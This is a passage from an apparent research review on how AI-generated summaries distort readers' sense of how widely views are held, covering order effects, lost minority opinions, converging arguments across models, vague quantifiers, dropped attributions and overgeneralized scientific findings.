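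On average, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the share of arguments on each side, but answers on individual issues were much less regular. With no arguments to read, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should be removed. It favored removal 93.3% of the time when given three arguments for and one against, but opposed it only 59.4% of the time when the numbers were reversed. When Llama 3.1 405B read only negative arguments about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it gave a negative verdict in every run. One positive argument cut the share of negative verdicts to 6.7%.

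A summary can always describe opinion as "mixed", which a forced choice doesn't allow, and one good argument can outweigh three bad ones. But a model that summarized opinions the way it makes forced choices could report a 3:1 split as near-unanimity on one topic and as an even split on another.

For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the results. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct. The models were worst at recognizing an uncertain effect and often picked a more definite answer, which is the same mistake as reporting mixed opinions as positive.

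DeepSeek V3 reached the review's conclusion 92.45% of the time when every study pointed to it, and 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to question weak studies. But the comparison is partly circular, because they used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study pointed to. If the model misread a study, the same error would make the study count as disagreeing with the review and lead the model to a wrong final answer.

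*ConflictScore* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use, in which three models wrote short reports from contradictory web passages on 100 questions. The reports often took a single stance, even when the prompt asked for balance. The measure may exaggerate the problem because it scores claims one at a time, so "A reports X; B reports Y" can count as two one-sided claims in a report that is balanced overall.

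Merging opinions can also make a summary too weak instead of exaggerating agreement. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of summaries with that of the original text. For Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by most of the models and 21.2% of those by the small model Phi-3 Mini.

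The order of the source texts still affects summaries by newer models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion (one for, one neutral and one against) in all six possible orders. The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, with no difference between the second and third positions.

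In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly seven models used their source documents. They estimated each document's contribution from how much its presence raised the probability of the summary's text, and converted the contributions to a score from 0 (equal) to 100. When the documents presented conflicting perspectives, GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.9. For a pair of documents, a score of 30 means that one contributes 65% and the other 35%. The models also generally favored earlier documents.

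Using the documents equally is a reasonable target for a claim about the documents read, because each side then gets space in proportion to its number of documents. Citation checks don't detect unequal use. On the same task, the documents supported 92.5% of gpt-oss-20b's claims, but its imbalance score was 34.5.

### Minority opinions in large deliberations

Governments and citizens' assemblies sometimes have to summarize hundreds of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well language models do this. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. Five models wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of these opinions.

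Another 4,500 people, who had not written any of the summarized comments, then judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how far it reflected their own perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model that could score any summary against any opinion, and then used it to score summaries by 18 models. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings of representation, which was better than the general-purpose models they tried but far from exact.

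To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether tariffs under the Trump administration would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. They identified minority opinions in two ways:

- **Self-identified:** people who answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who weren't sure counted as non-minority.
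- **Unusual text:** the 10% of comments least like their neighbors in meaning, selected separately within each stance on tariffs and within each topic on AI.

Self-identified minorities and people who wrote unusual comments both got lower representation scores than everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1. For self-identified minorities, the gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For people who wrote unusual comments, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Group size doesn't explain these gaps, because randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. Across all ten original questions, the average gap for unusual comments was about 0.036.

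These differences are small. In the researchers' conversion, one point on the five-point rating equals 0.125, so a gap of 0.04 is about a third of a point, and the largest gap is about two thirds. The random comparison also does not rule out that the judge gives low scores to vague or unusual comments, whatever the summary contains. Self-identified minorities often expressed uncertainty ("I'm not sure"), which is hard for any summary to reflect.

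Neither definition identifies the side with fewer supporters. People can wrongly believe that their view is rare. The search for unusual comments ran within each stance, so it could select someone on the larger side who had an odd reason, such as the respondent who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Of all the people who met at least one definition, fewer than 10% met both.

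A lower score therefore doesn't show that a summary overstated how many people agree. The summary "Most respondents expected harm, while a few expected benefits" could be exactly right and still represent the few less well, because it gives their views less room. A summary could also explain every view well but wrongly call one of them "widely held". The scores do suggest that unusual reasons and views tend to drop out during merging. If enough of them drop out, a reader can't tell from the summary that anyone disagreed.

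The researchers found no consistent effect of order among 500 or 1,000 comments, in contrast to Ma's result with three articles. Short comments often repeat each other, so a summary may lose little when the model neglects some of them. The average quality of the summaries stopped improving after about 100 comments, which suggests the models made little use of the rest.

### Answers from memory

When a model answers from memory, its overall statement reflects how often each view appeared in its training text and how developers later trained it to respond, neither of which is a survey of experts or the public.

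When Triedman and Shmatikov gave models no arguments, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. That consistency is very weak evidence of how many people agree. Seven models overwhelmingly favored taking the US penny out of circulation, while Llama 3.1 8B favored keeping it every time. Someone who asked a single model 100 times could therefore get near-unanimous answers in either direction, depending on the model.

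Later training also seems to narrow the range of topics models raise. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compares base models, trained only to continue text, with the same models after further training as assistants. On climate change and homelessness, the base models covered the widest range of topics. Larger assistant versions covered a narrower range than smaller ones, although the leading models recovered some of the lost range. A model that never raises an issue is likely to omit views on it, although a narrow set of topics is not the same as a narrow set of opinions.

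### The same argument from different models

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that users can get around one model's habits by asking several. The study compared 1,039 essays by people in 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models from different companies. Each model received only the debate question and wrote several essays, from which the researchers took one representative main argument.

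An argument counted as unique if no other argument in the sample substantially overlapped with it. To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size, with at most five arguments. For instance, if two of the nine writers in a debate share an argument and one of their essays is in a sample of five, there is a 50% chance that the other essay is left out and the argument looks unique. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from the magazine *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

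One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the same argument, that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about hand washing, advertising, religious purification and differences between cultures. A reader who consulted all five chatbots could reasonably have taken the models' argument for the mainstream view.

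In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' main arguments overlapped with at least one human argument, so the models weren't inventing positions. But agreement between models can be mistaken for agreement between people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents that a population simulated from several models "is not several populations". The same applies to a user who compares chatbots. If people publish the essays, later searches may also find many pages that make the same argument in different words, which text-matching copy detectors would treat as independent.

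Asking for variety helped in part. When Kim and colleagues told each model to make its essays as different as possible, between 45% and 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

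It isn't clear why the models converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar answers across models on a wide range of open-ended requests, but does not establish a cause. Kim and colleagues found that six automatic evaluators, including some trained on human preferences, tended to favor essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. Developers who train models with such evaluators could reward this convergence.

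The gap between people and models probably overstates how varied ordinary opinion is, because the newspaper invited the writers, and an editor commissioning a debate has good reason to avoid similar essays. The models also wrote their own essays and were not asked to report what other people think, so the 3.4% is not an error rate for summaries.

The models also took weaker stances than the people. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays strongly supported or opposed the proposition, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. So the models repeat each other's arguments but are not more one-sided than people, and their shared answer is often a compromise. A compromise can also misrepresent opinion. If 60 people want the congestion charge and 40 want it scrapped, "a modest charge with generous exemptions" sounds like the middle of the debate, but it might be a position that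 none of the 100 people hold.

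## What readers understand by "some", "most" and "consensus"

A model that has merged the opinions correctly still has to put the result into words. If 60 of 100 comments favour the congestion charge, it could write "most", "many" or "widely supported", but only "60 of the 100" gives every reader the same number.

### Fixed and vague quantifiers

"All", "none" and "more than half" have fixed thresholds, so one dissenter is enough to make "all" false. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) calls such words crisp. Vague quantifiers, such as "many" and "a few", have borderline cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. "Widely" is vague in the same way.

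The threshold for "many" also depends on the subject. *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard linguistic theory, in which "many" means more than some number that depends on the context, including what people expected. If 20% of climate scientists rejected human-caused warming, that would be many, but 20% of voters would be far fewer than people expect for one of two main parties.

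"Many" can also refer to a number instead of a share. Three hundred economists are many, even if they make up 2% of a profession of 15,000. A reader who sees "many economists oppose the charge" may well assume a much larger share.

"Some" and "most" have literal minimums but vague everyday meanings. Literally, "some" means at least one (or at least two, with a plural noun), and "most" means more than half. By that standard, 51% and 99% of a group both count as "most" and also as "some".

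### Why "some" suggests "not most"

Few people would describe 99% as "some", because listeners assume that a speaker who could have made a stronger claim would have made it. "All economists agree" is stronger than "some economists agree" because the first implies the second but not the reverse, so readers who see "some" infer "not all". For the same reason, a reader who sees "some economists support congestion charges" will probably conclude that most don't. Like the plural in "critics say", this is an implicature, and a writer can cancel it ("some economists, in fact most of them").

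The sentence would therefore badly understate support among the Australian economists, 96% of whom agreed with the proposal in their poll. "Some" can mislead as much as "most", even though it looks cautious.

Adding "a" before "few" can also change the impression. Wong and colleagues describe earlier experiments on "few" and "a few". "A few people were at the party" draws attention to the people who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. "A few economists object" and "few economists object" could describe the same poll, but the first makes the objection sound worth hearing.

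"Consensus" and "critics say" don't specify what share of people hold a view. "Critics say" could describe 1% of commentators or 90%. "Consensus" implies broad agreement, but in a committee it may mean that nobody objects, while climate researchers use it for agreement of about 97%. Others might use it for whatever the leading organisations in a field recommend. A reader who sees "consensus" in a summary can't tell which meaning applies.

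### Percentages behind the words

Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, created a dataset called QuRe that links quantifiers to percentages. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing a percentage and asked annotators to replace it with one of 15 words, changing the meaning as little as possible. For example, annotators replaced "about 10%" with "some" in a sentence about how many of the drummers at Waterloo were boys under 16. The dataset has 744 sentences, each with the word that at least two of its three annotators chose.

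The annotators often chose different words for the same percentage. Their agreement was 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average percentages were still in a sensible order, at 7% for "few", 22% for "some", 69% for "most" and 89% for "all". The average for "all" shows that people use the word loosely, even though it strictly means 100%.

Those figures describe how people choose a word for a known percentage. Readers have to infer the percentage from the word, so Li and colleagues also asked 25 people what range of percentages each word covers. The ranges for "few" and "most" barely overlapped, and the range for "some" was closer to "few" than to "most".

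They then built a listener model, which recovers a percentage range from a sentence. It uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another. A literal listener would score how well "some kites are made of plastic" supports "10% of kites are made of plastic", then 20%, and so on. This works badly because "some" doesn't strongly support any particular percentage.

The improved version, called a pragmatic listener, reverses the question. It starts from each percentage and asks how well that would justify the word:

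score of a percentage, given the word ∝ (how well the percentage supports the word) × (how plausible the percentage is beforehand)

For the kites, the literal listener's range was 80–100% and the pragmatic listener's was 10–50%. Li and colleagues showed people both ranges, and 62% preferred the pragmatic listener's.

Across all the sentences tested this way, the pragmatic listener's ranges were roughly 0–30% for "few", 10–50% for "some" and 60–100% for "most", close to the ranges people gave. But for "most owls live in forests", 66% of people preferred the literal listener's 80–100% to the pragmatic listener's 60–100%. At least in that sentence, those people took "most" to mean far more than a bare majority.

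The ranges are more reliable as averages than for individual sentences. On QuRe, the pragmatic listener's best single guess fell within the correct range only 25% of the time, compared with 24% for the literal listener and 8% for random guessing. The correct ranges were often narrow. For a sentence about 2 of 27 schoolchildren (7%) recognising a website as a hoax, the annotators wrote "few", and the listener recovered 0–5%.

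Li and colleagues also warn that the meaning of a quantifier depends on the subject and on the reader's background. Their annotators were in the United States, and many of the sentences were about topics such as animals, food and population statistics. Readers could interpret the same quantifiers differently in a sentence about the share of experts who hold an opinion.

### How models use the same words

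If models and people use a word for different shares, a model can mislead readers even when it uses the word consistently. Montero and colleagues tested this with 240 people, 40 in each of six languages, and five models that can process images. Each image contained 100 black squares and white circles. The participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe how many were squares, and then estimated the percentage. The estimate helped separate counting mistakes from differences in what the words mean.

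In every language, people used "most" most frequently when they thought 91–100% of the shapes were squares. o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, two models trained to reason at length before answering, used it most frequently for ranges between 51% and 70%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, used it most frequently for 51–60%. GPT-4o also used "most" for shares below half, which is wrong even by the word's literal meaning.

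The models with reasoning training also used "many" for lower percentages than people did. Half of the models' uses fell between 30% and 50%, while half of people's fell between 40% and 80%.

People's threshold for "most" is probably lower than these results suggest, because the list of options had no "all" or "nearly all", which left "most" as the strongest word available for 95%. The models had the same options but used "most" mainly for small majorities. If they do the same in summaries, a model could write "most" for 55% support and leave a reader imagining 80% or 90%.

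Wong and colleagues collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how accurately sentences with vague quantifiers, such as "There are many apples in the image", described 1,089 photographs. As the number of objects grew, the ratings for "many" rose gradually, with no obvious point at which the word began to apply. The ratings for "many" and "a lot of" were almost identical, so a summary that switches between them for variety probably does no harm.

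The models' results depended heavily on the test. When the researchers asked about the amount of an object and measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, the two best models correlated with the human ratings at 0.52 and 0.54 for "a lot of", but only at about 0.2 for "some". Most of the resemblance to human ratings disappeared when the prompt only asked for a description of the image. The models were also inconsistent between judging a sentence and producing one. An LLM judge that accepts "many" in a summary may therefore apply a different standard than it would when writing.

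Both studies used images, and several of the models are small or old. A related study used newer models and plain text, although it tested words for how likely an event is, not for what share of people hold a view. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, convert 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people did. But the models gave "possible" an average of about 51, compared with 37 in older studies of people, and they also gave higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable".

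### When a quantifier is faithful

A quantifier is faithful if the measured prevalence of the view falls within the range that readers assign to the word. This test is stricter than literal truth. The table applies the ranges from Li and colleagues to the congestion-charge example and the Australian poll.

| Sentence | Measured prevalence | Readers' range | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most of the documents oppose the charge" | 58% | 60–100% | No, narrowly |
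| "Some commentators oppose the charge" | 37.5% | 10–50% | Yes |
| "Some economists on the panel supported the proposal" | 96% | 10–50% | No, far too weak |
| "Few economists on the panel disagreed" | 4% or less | 0–30% | Yes |

The first sentence is literally true, and a miss of two percentage points hardly matters when the boundary is so rough. But if readers take "most" to start at 80%, as many did for the owls, the miss is 22 points. A developer applying the definition has to decide which readers to ask and how many of them must accept a percentage for it to count as part of the range.

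Nobody can apply this test to "consensus" or "critics say" until someone measures what readers take those phrases to mean. In the meantime, a summary can avoid the problem by giving a count, such as "seven of the 12 documents oppose the charge", which doesn't depend on how readers interpret "most".

### What claims about agreement do to readers

Most of the direct evidence on how breadth claims affect readers comes from research on climate change, where the public greatly underestimates how far scientists agree. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) tested a vague claim against numerical ones. The researchers showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement stating how many climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Each group saw one of five wordings: "an overwhelming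 majority", "more than 9 out of 10", "97 out of 100", "97%" or "97.5%". A control group saw a phone advertisement instead. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had reached this conclusion.

The control group's average estimate was 63%. People who read "an overwhelming majority" gave an average estimate of 62%, and those who read "97.5%" gave 78%. Overall, the numerical messages produced estimates about 13 points higher than the verbal one. The phrase also did not raise people's confidence in their estimates, which was 46 out of 100, compared with 49 in the control group and 68 for "97.5%".

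Each group had about 185 people, whose estimates varied widely, so the experiment could have missed an effect of three or four points. It also partly tested memory, because the advertisement was no longer visible when people answered, and it is easier to remember and repeat a number than to turn a phrase into one. Still, this is surprisingly weak evidence that vague claims about breadth of opinion sway readers. Readers may interpret the phrase to fit what they already believed. But climate change is a familiar subject, and someone who has never heard of a dispute has no earlier estimate to rely on.

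Numerical claims change what people think experts believe, but they have much less effect on what people believe themselves. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) asked 1,104 Americans for their views before and after messages about the consensus, in forms such as plain text, pie charts and metaphors. The messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points relative to a control group. The paper argues that this perception is a "gateway" that changes people's beliefs about climate change and how much they worry about it, which in turn changes their support for action.

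In their statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement raised belief in human causation by 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. The 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement would therefore raise belief by about two points and, through the model's remaining steps, support for public action by only about half a point.

The later steps are also less secure than the first. The experiment randomly assigned messages but couldn't do the same for perceptions of agreement, so the claim that those perceptions caused the other changes depends on the statistical model. Republicans responded more to the messages than Democrats, perhaps because their estimates had more room to rise. This result didn't support critics who had argued that people reject information that conflicts with their politics, and that consensus messages could even backfire. The researchers accept the objection that a controlled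 experiment may overstate the effect in ordinary life, where people also hear opposing messages.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, repeated the test with 10,527 people. They measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree had these effects:

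- **Perceived agreement among scientists:** 0.47.
- **Belief that climate change is real and human-caused:** 0.06 to 0.10.
- **Worry:** 0.05, with a margin of error that included zero.
- **Support for public action:** no direct effect.

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before and on those who had underestimated the agreement most. The participants came from convenience samples, in which 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

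In both studies, people estimated scientific agreement before seeing the message, which may have inflated the results. In a second experiment, Myers and colleagues found that people who made such an estimate first gave higher figures afterwards than people who didn't. People who read "97% of experts" in a chatbot's answer usually haven't just made an estimate, so the figure may influence them less.

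All of these messages were broadly accurate, so none of the experiments tested an inflated claim. A reader who can't check the figure has no obvious reason to react differently to a false 97%, but that is an inference. There is more direct evidence about claims that understate agreement. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments with 207 and 755 Americans and found that misinformation about climate change lowered estimates of scientific agreement, which in turn reduced support for action. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites an experiment in which false balance, in the form of news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, also reduced perceived agreement.

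Readers can also overestimate agreement when a text makes no claim about how widely a view is held. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several articles that reached the same conclusion. In one condition the articles relied on different primary sources, and in the other they all relied on the same one. People were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable. Some of that confidence could be reasonable if readers assume that each journalist checked the source. But the result suggests that showing a reader five citations won't correct an inflated "most" if the five share an origin, as the trade association's reprints do.

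### Experiments with AI summaries

Experiments on readers of AI summaries have varied which side a summary takes or how positive it sounds, but not its claims about how many people hold a view. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 American adults viewed a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results that emphasized benefits, four that emphasized harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a GPT-4o summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

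The summaries shifted attitudes even though they contained only information already in the results. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers of the benefit version were more favourable (*d* = 0.25) and readers of the harm version were less favourable (*d* = 0.27). The two groups ended up about 0.8 points apart on a six-point scale. Harm summaries also affected people's intentions and policy support, while benefit summaries' effects on those measures were too small to distinguish from chance. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

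This is close to the effect of dropping one side when merging opinions, since each summary turned an evenly divided page into a one-sided account. The summary of raw milk's benefits included phrases such as "are believed to strengthen the immune system", which suggests wide agreement without specifying who believes it. But no group saw the same summary without these phrases, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wording contributed. People also couldn't click on the results, and because they answered the questions right after viewing the page, the experiment doesn't show whether the shifts last.

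A smaller experiment found a much larger effect on shopping decisions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, from the University of California San Diego, compared neutral or negative product reviews with AI summaries that wrongly made them positive. People who read the summaries chose to buy the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The published abstract describes readers of summaries as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely.

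The experiment had 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Such changes were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that only about 4% of each model's summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive. The 32-point gap is therefore the effect of a bad error, and the average summary would have much less influence. The texts also differed in length as well as tone, because one group read full reviews and the other read short summaries. A third group with short, accurate summaries would have shown how much of the gap came from the falsely positive tone.

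## How attribution and qualifications drop out of the wording

A summary can make a view look widely held without using a word like "most" or "consensus". Suppose a trade association claims that a congestion charge will hurt shops. If a model writes "critics say the charge will hurt shops", it presents one organisation as several. If it writes only "the charge will hurt shops", readers can't tell who made the claim and may well assume that nobody disputes it.

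Researchers have studied this loss of attribution and two related changes. Models turn findings about particular groups of people into general statements, and the citations they write for scientific papers contain less disagreement than those written by humans.

### A named speaker becomes a group or a fact

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, publishes *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a guide to the mistakes AI assistants make with news. In one example, Czech Radio journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does.

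- **Before:** The politician Alexandr Vondra praises NATO membership in an interview.
- **After:** Copilot's answer gives it as a fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history".

Vondra may be right, but a reader of the answer can't tell that this is one politician's opinion. In another case, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it calculated its tariffs as fact, without attributing it or mentioning that several economists had rejected it.

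Other answers replaced a speaker with a group. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Google's Gemini whether the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán is a dictator, the answer referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources", though SVT had not criticised him. The answer's last sentence gave the views of "many commentators, including SVT", but cited only one page from an American think tank. An answer about bird flu cited "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", which presents a news organisation that reports on experts as an expert itself.

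The BBC-EBU study behind the guide gives some idea of how common these errors are. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether they separated opinion from fact and attributed opinions accurately. On that measure, 6% of the answers had a significant problem, one that could materially mislead a reader. The four assistants had similar rates. The rate ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, but each rated only about 120 answers, and some may have been stricter than others.

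For disputed subjects, 6% is probably too low, because the questions included some that need few opinions, if any, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The assistants do seem to have been improving, though. In the BBC's own data, the rate fell from 12% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 3% of 237 answers about six months later, even though the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants the first time. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 report in July 2026, which suggests that the broadcasters had not published a newer round by then.

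The journalists also found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, but that figure covers missing and irrelevant links as well as false attributions. One type of false attribution was crediting a claim to a broadcaster, with a phrase like "sources such as RTBF say", while linking to a different organisation or giving no direct link. Gemini did this in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did it in more than 4%. The test may have encouraged this, because every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

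Attribution can also disappear when the user supplies all the documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them) on 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Gemini and NotebookLM received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, while ChatGPT received 10 or 100 because it could take no more. Each tool was asked five questions, which ranged from a request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed queries about particular court cases.

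Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support, and those 12 averaged about three each. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. A few responses contained made-up quotations. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, such as calling an article "written for a general audience", or they dropped an attribution. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Even when the models hedged with "is seen as", they left out who held the view.

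All three tools, including NotebookLM, dropped attributions like this. A citation does not fully solve the problem, because a link to the hearing would seem to support the sentence unless the reader opened it and noticed who was speaking.

The study did not count lost attributions separately, so 30% is an upper limit on the share of these responses that dropped an attribution. One researcher labelled all the responses, which covered only one topic. The study is better evidence that the error happens across tools than of how often it happens.

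### A finding becomes a general statement

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tests whether summaries make scientific results sound broader than the originals did. One example is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide.

- **Before:** The researchers report that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg were better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes.
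- **After:** LLaMA 3.3 70B writes that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

The summary omits the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it describes young patients in general rather than the particular patients in the trial.

Linguists call a sentence like the second one a generic. It has no quantifier, so it gives readers even less idea of the number than "some" or "most", which at least suggest a rough range. "Children like sweets" could mean that some, most or all children do. Peters and Chin-Yee studied claims about research results, not about how many people hold an opinion, but the same change would turn "three of the eight commentators oppose the charge" into "commentators oppose the charge".

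They tested 10 models on 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals, and tested some of the models on 100 full medical articles too. With different prompts, settings and repeat runs, this produced 4,900 summaries. Two researchers coded a text as "generalized" if any of its claims about results had at least one of these features:

- **A generic:** a present-tense claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
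- **The present tense:** "the treatment reduces pain" instead of "the treatment reduced pain".
- **A recommendation:** "doctors should consider the treatment" where the original only described a result.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first when the models were simply asked for a summary and then when they were also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

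| Model | Simple request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. They get this range by subtracting the 20 original abstracts from the table's numbers. The low end comes from DeepSeek's 46 and the high end from LLaMA's 93. The range depends on the prompt as well as the model. Its percentages are net figures because a few summaries were narrower than their originals.

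The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is convincing for Claude 2, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, almost the same number, and the paper counts it among the models that overgeneralized. (Its p-value of 0.047 actually misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this analysis.)

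Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 overall, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy had an effect like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the instruction might have led to longer summaries. One broad sentence is enough to make a whole summary count as generalized, and a longer summary has more chances to include one. Telling the model instead to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

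GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the 100 full articles, which experts had already summarized for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio can make a difference in proportions sound much larger than it is. For example, the paper gives LLaMA 3.3 70B an odds ratio of 39 relative to the original abstracts, but the proportions in its table are 89% for the model and 20% for the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as high.

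Companies have since replaced all ten models, so the percentages describe systems from 2023 to early 2025. In that period, newer models were often worse. The count rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models and from 19 to 40 across the three Claude models, although it fell from 65 to 41 between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that companies train models on ratings from people who prefer confident, widely applicable answers. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it and gives no firm basis for predicting how current models would do.

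### Whether the difference is only one of genre

Some of these changes may be harmless. Medical journals usually report results in the past tense, while a person explaining a study to a friend would naturally use the present. A model that changes "was associated" to "is associated" may just be adopting a conversational style, without making a bolder claim.

The paper's data partly support this objection. In its breakdown of changes for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both numbers are 41 out of 200. The match is unsurprising because generics are in the present tense by definition, but it means that the headline measure mostly reflects whether a summary has a present-tense result when the original has none.

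A small change in wording can be enough to overgeneralize a finding. One of the listed examples, DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery, differs from the original mainly in the word "is". It still specifies adults with obesity and a comparison with patients who had no surgery.

The increase also comes mostly from the medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from science and psychology journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion. Between 81 and 95 of each older model's summaries of them did, depending on the model and the prompt. This fits the idea that the models were undoing a convention of medical journals. However, only 12 of the science and psychology abstracts could become broader under this coding, so the test could have found only a small increase.

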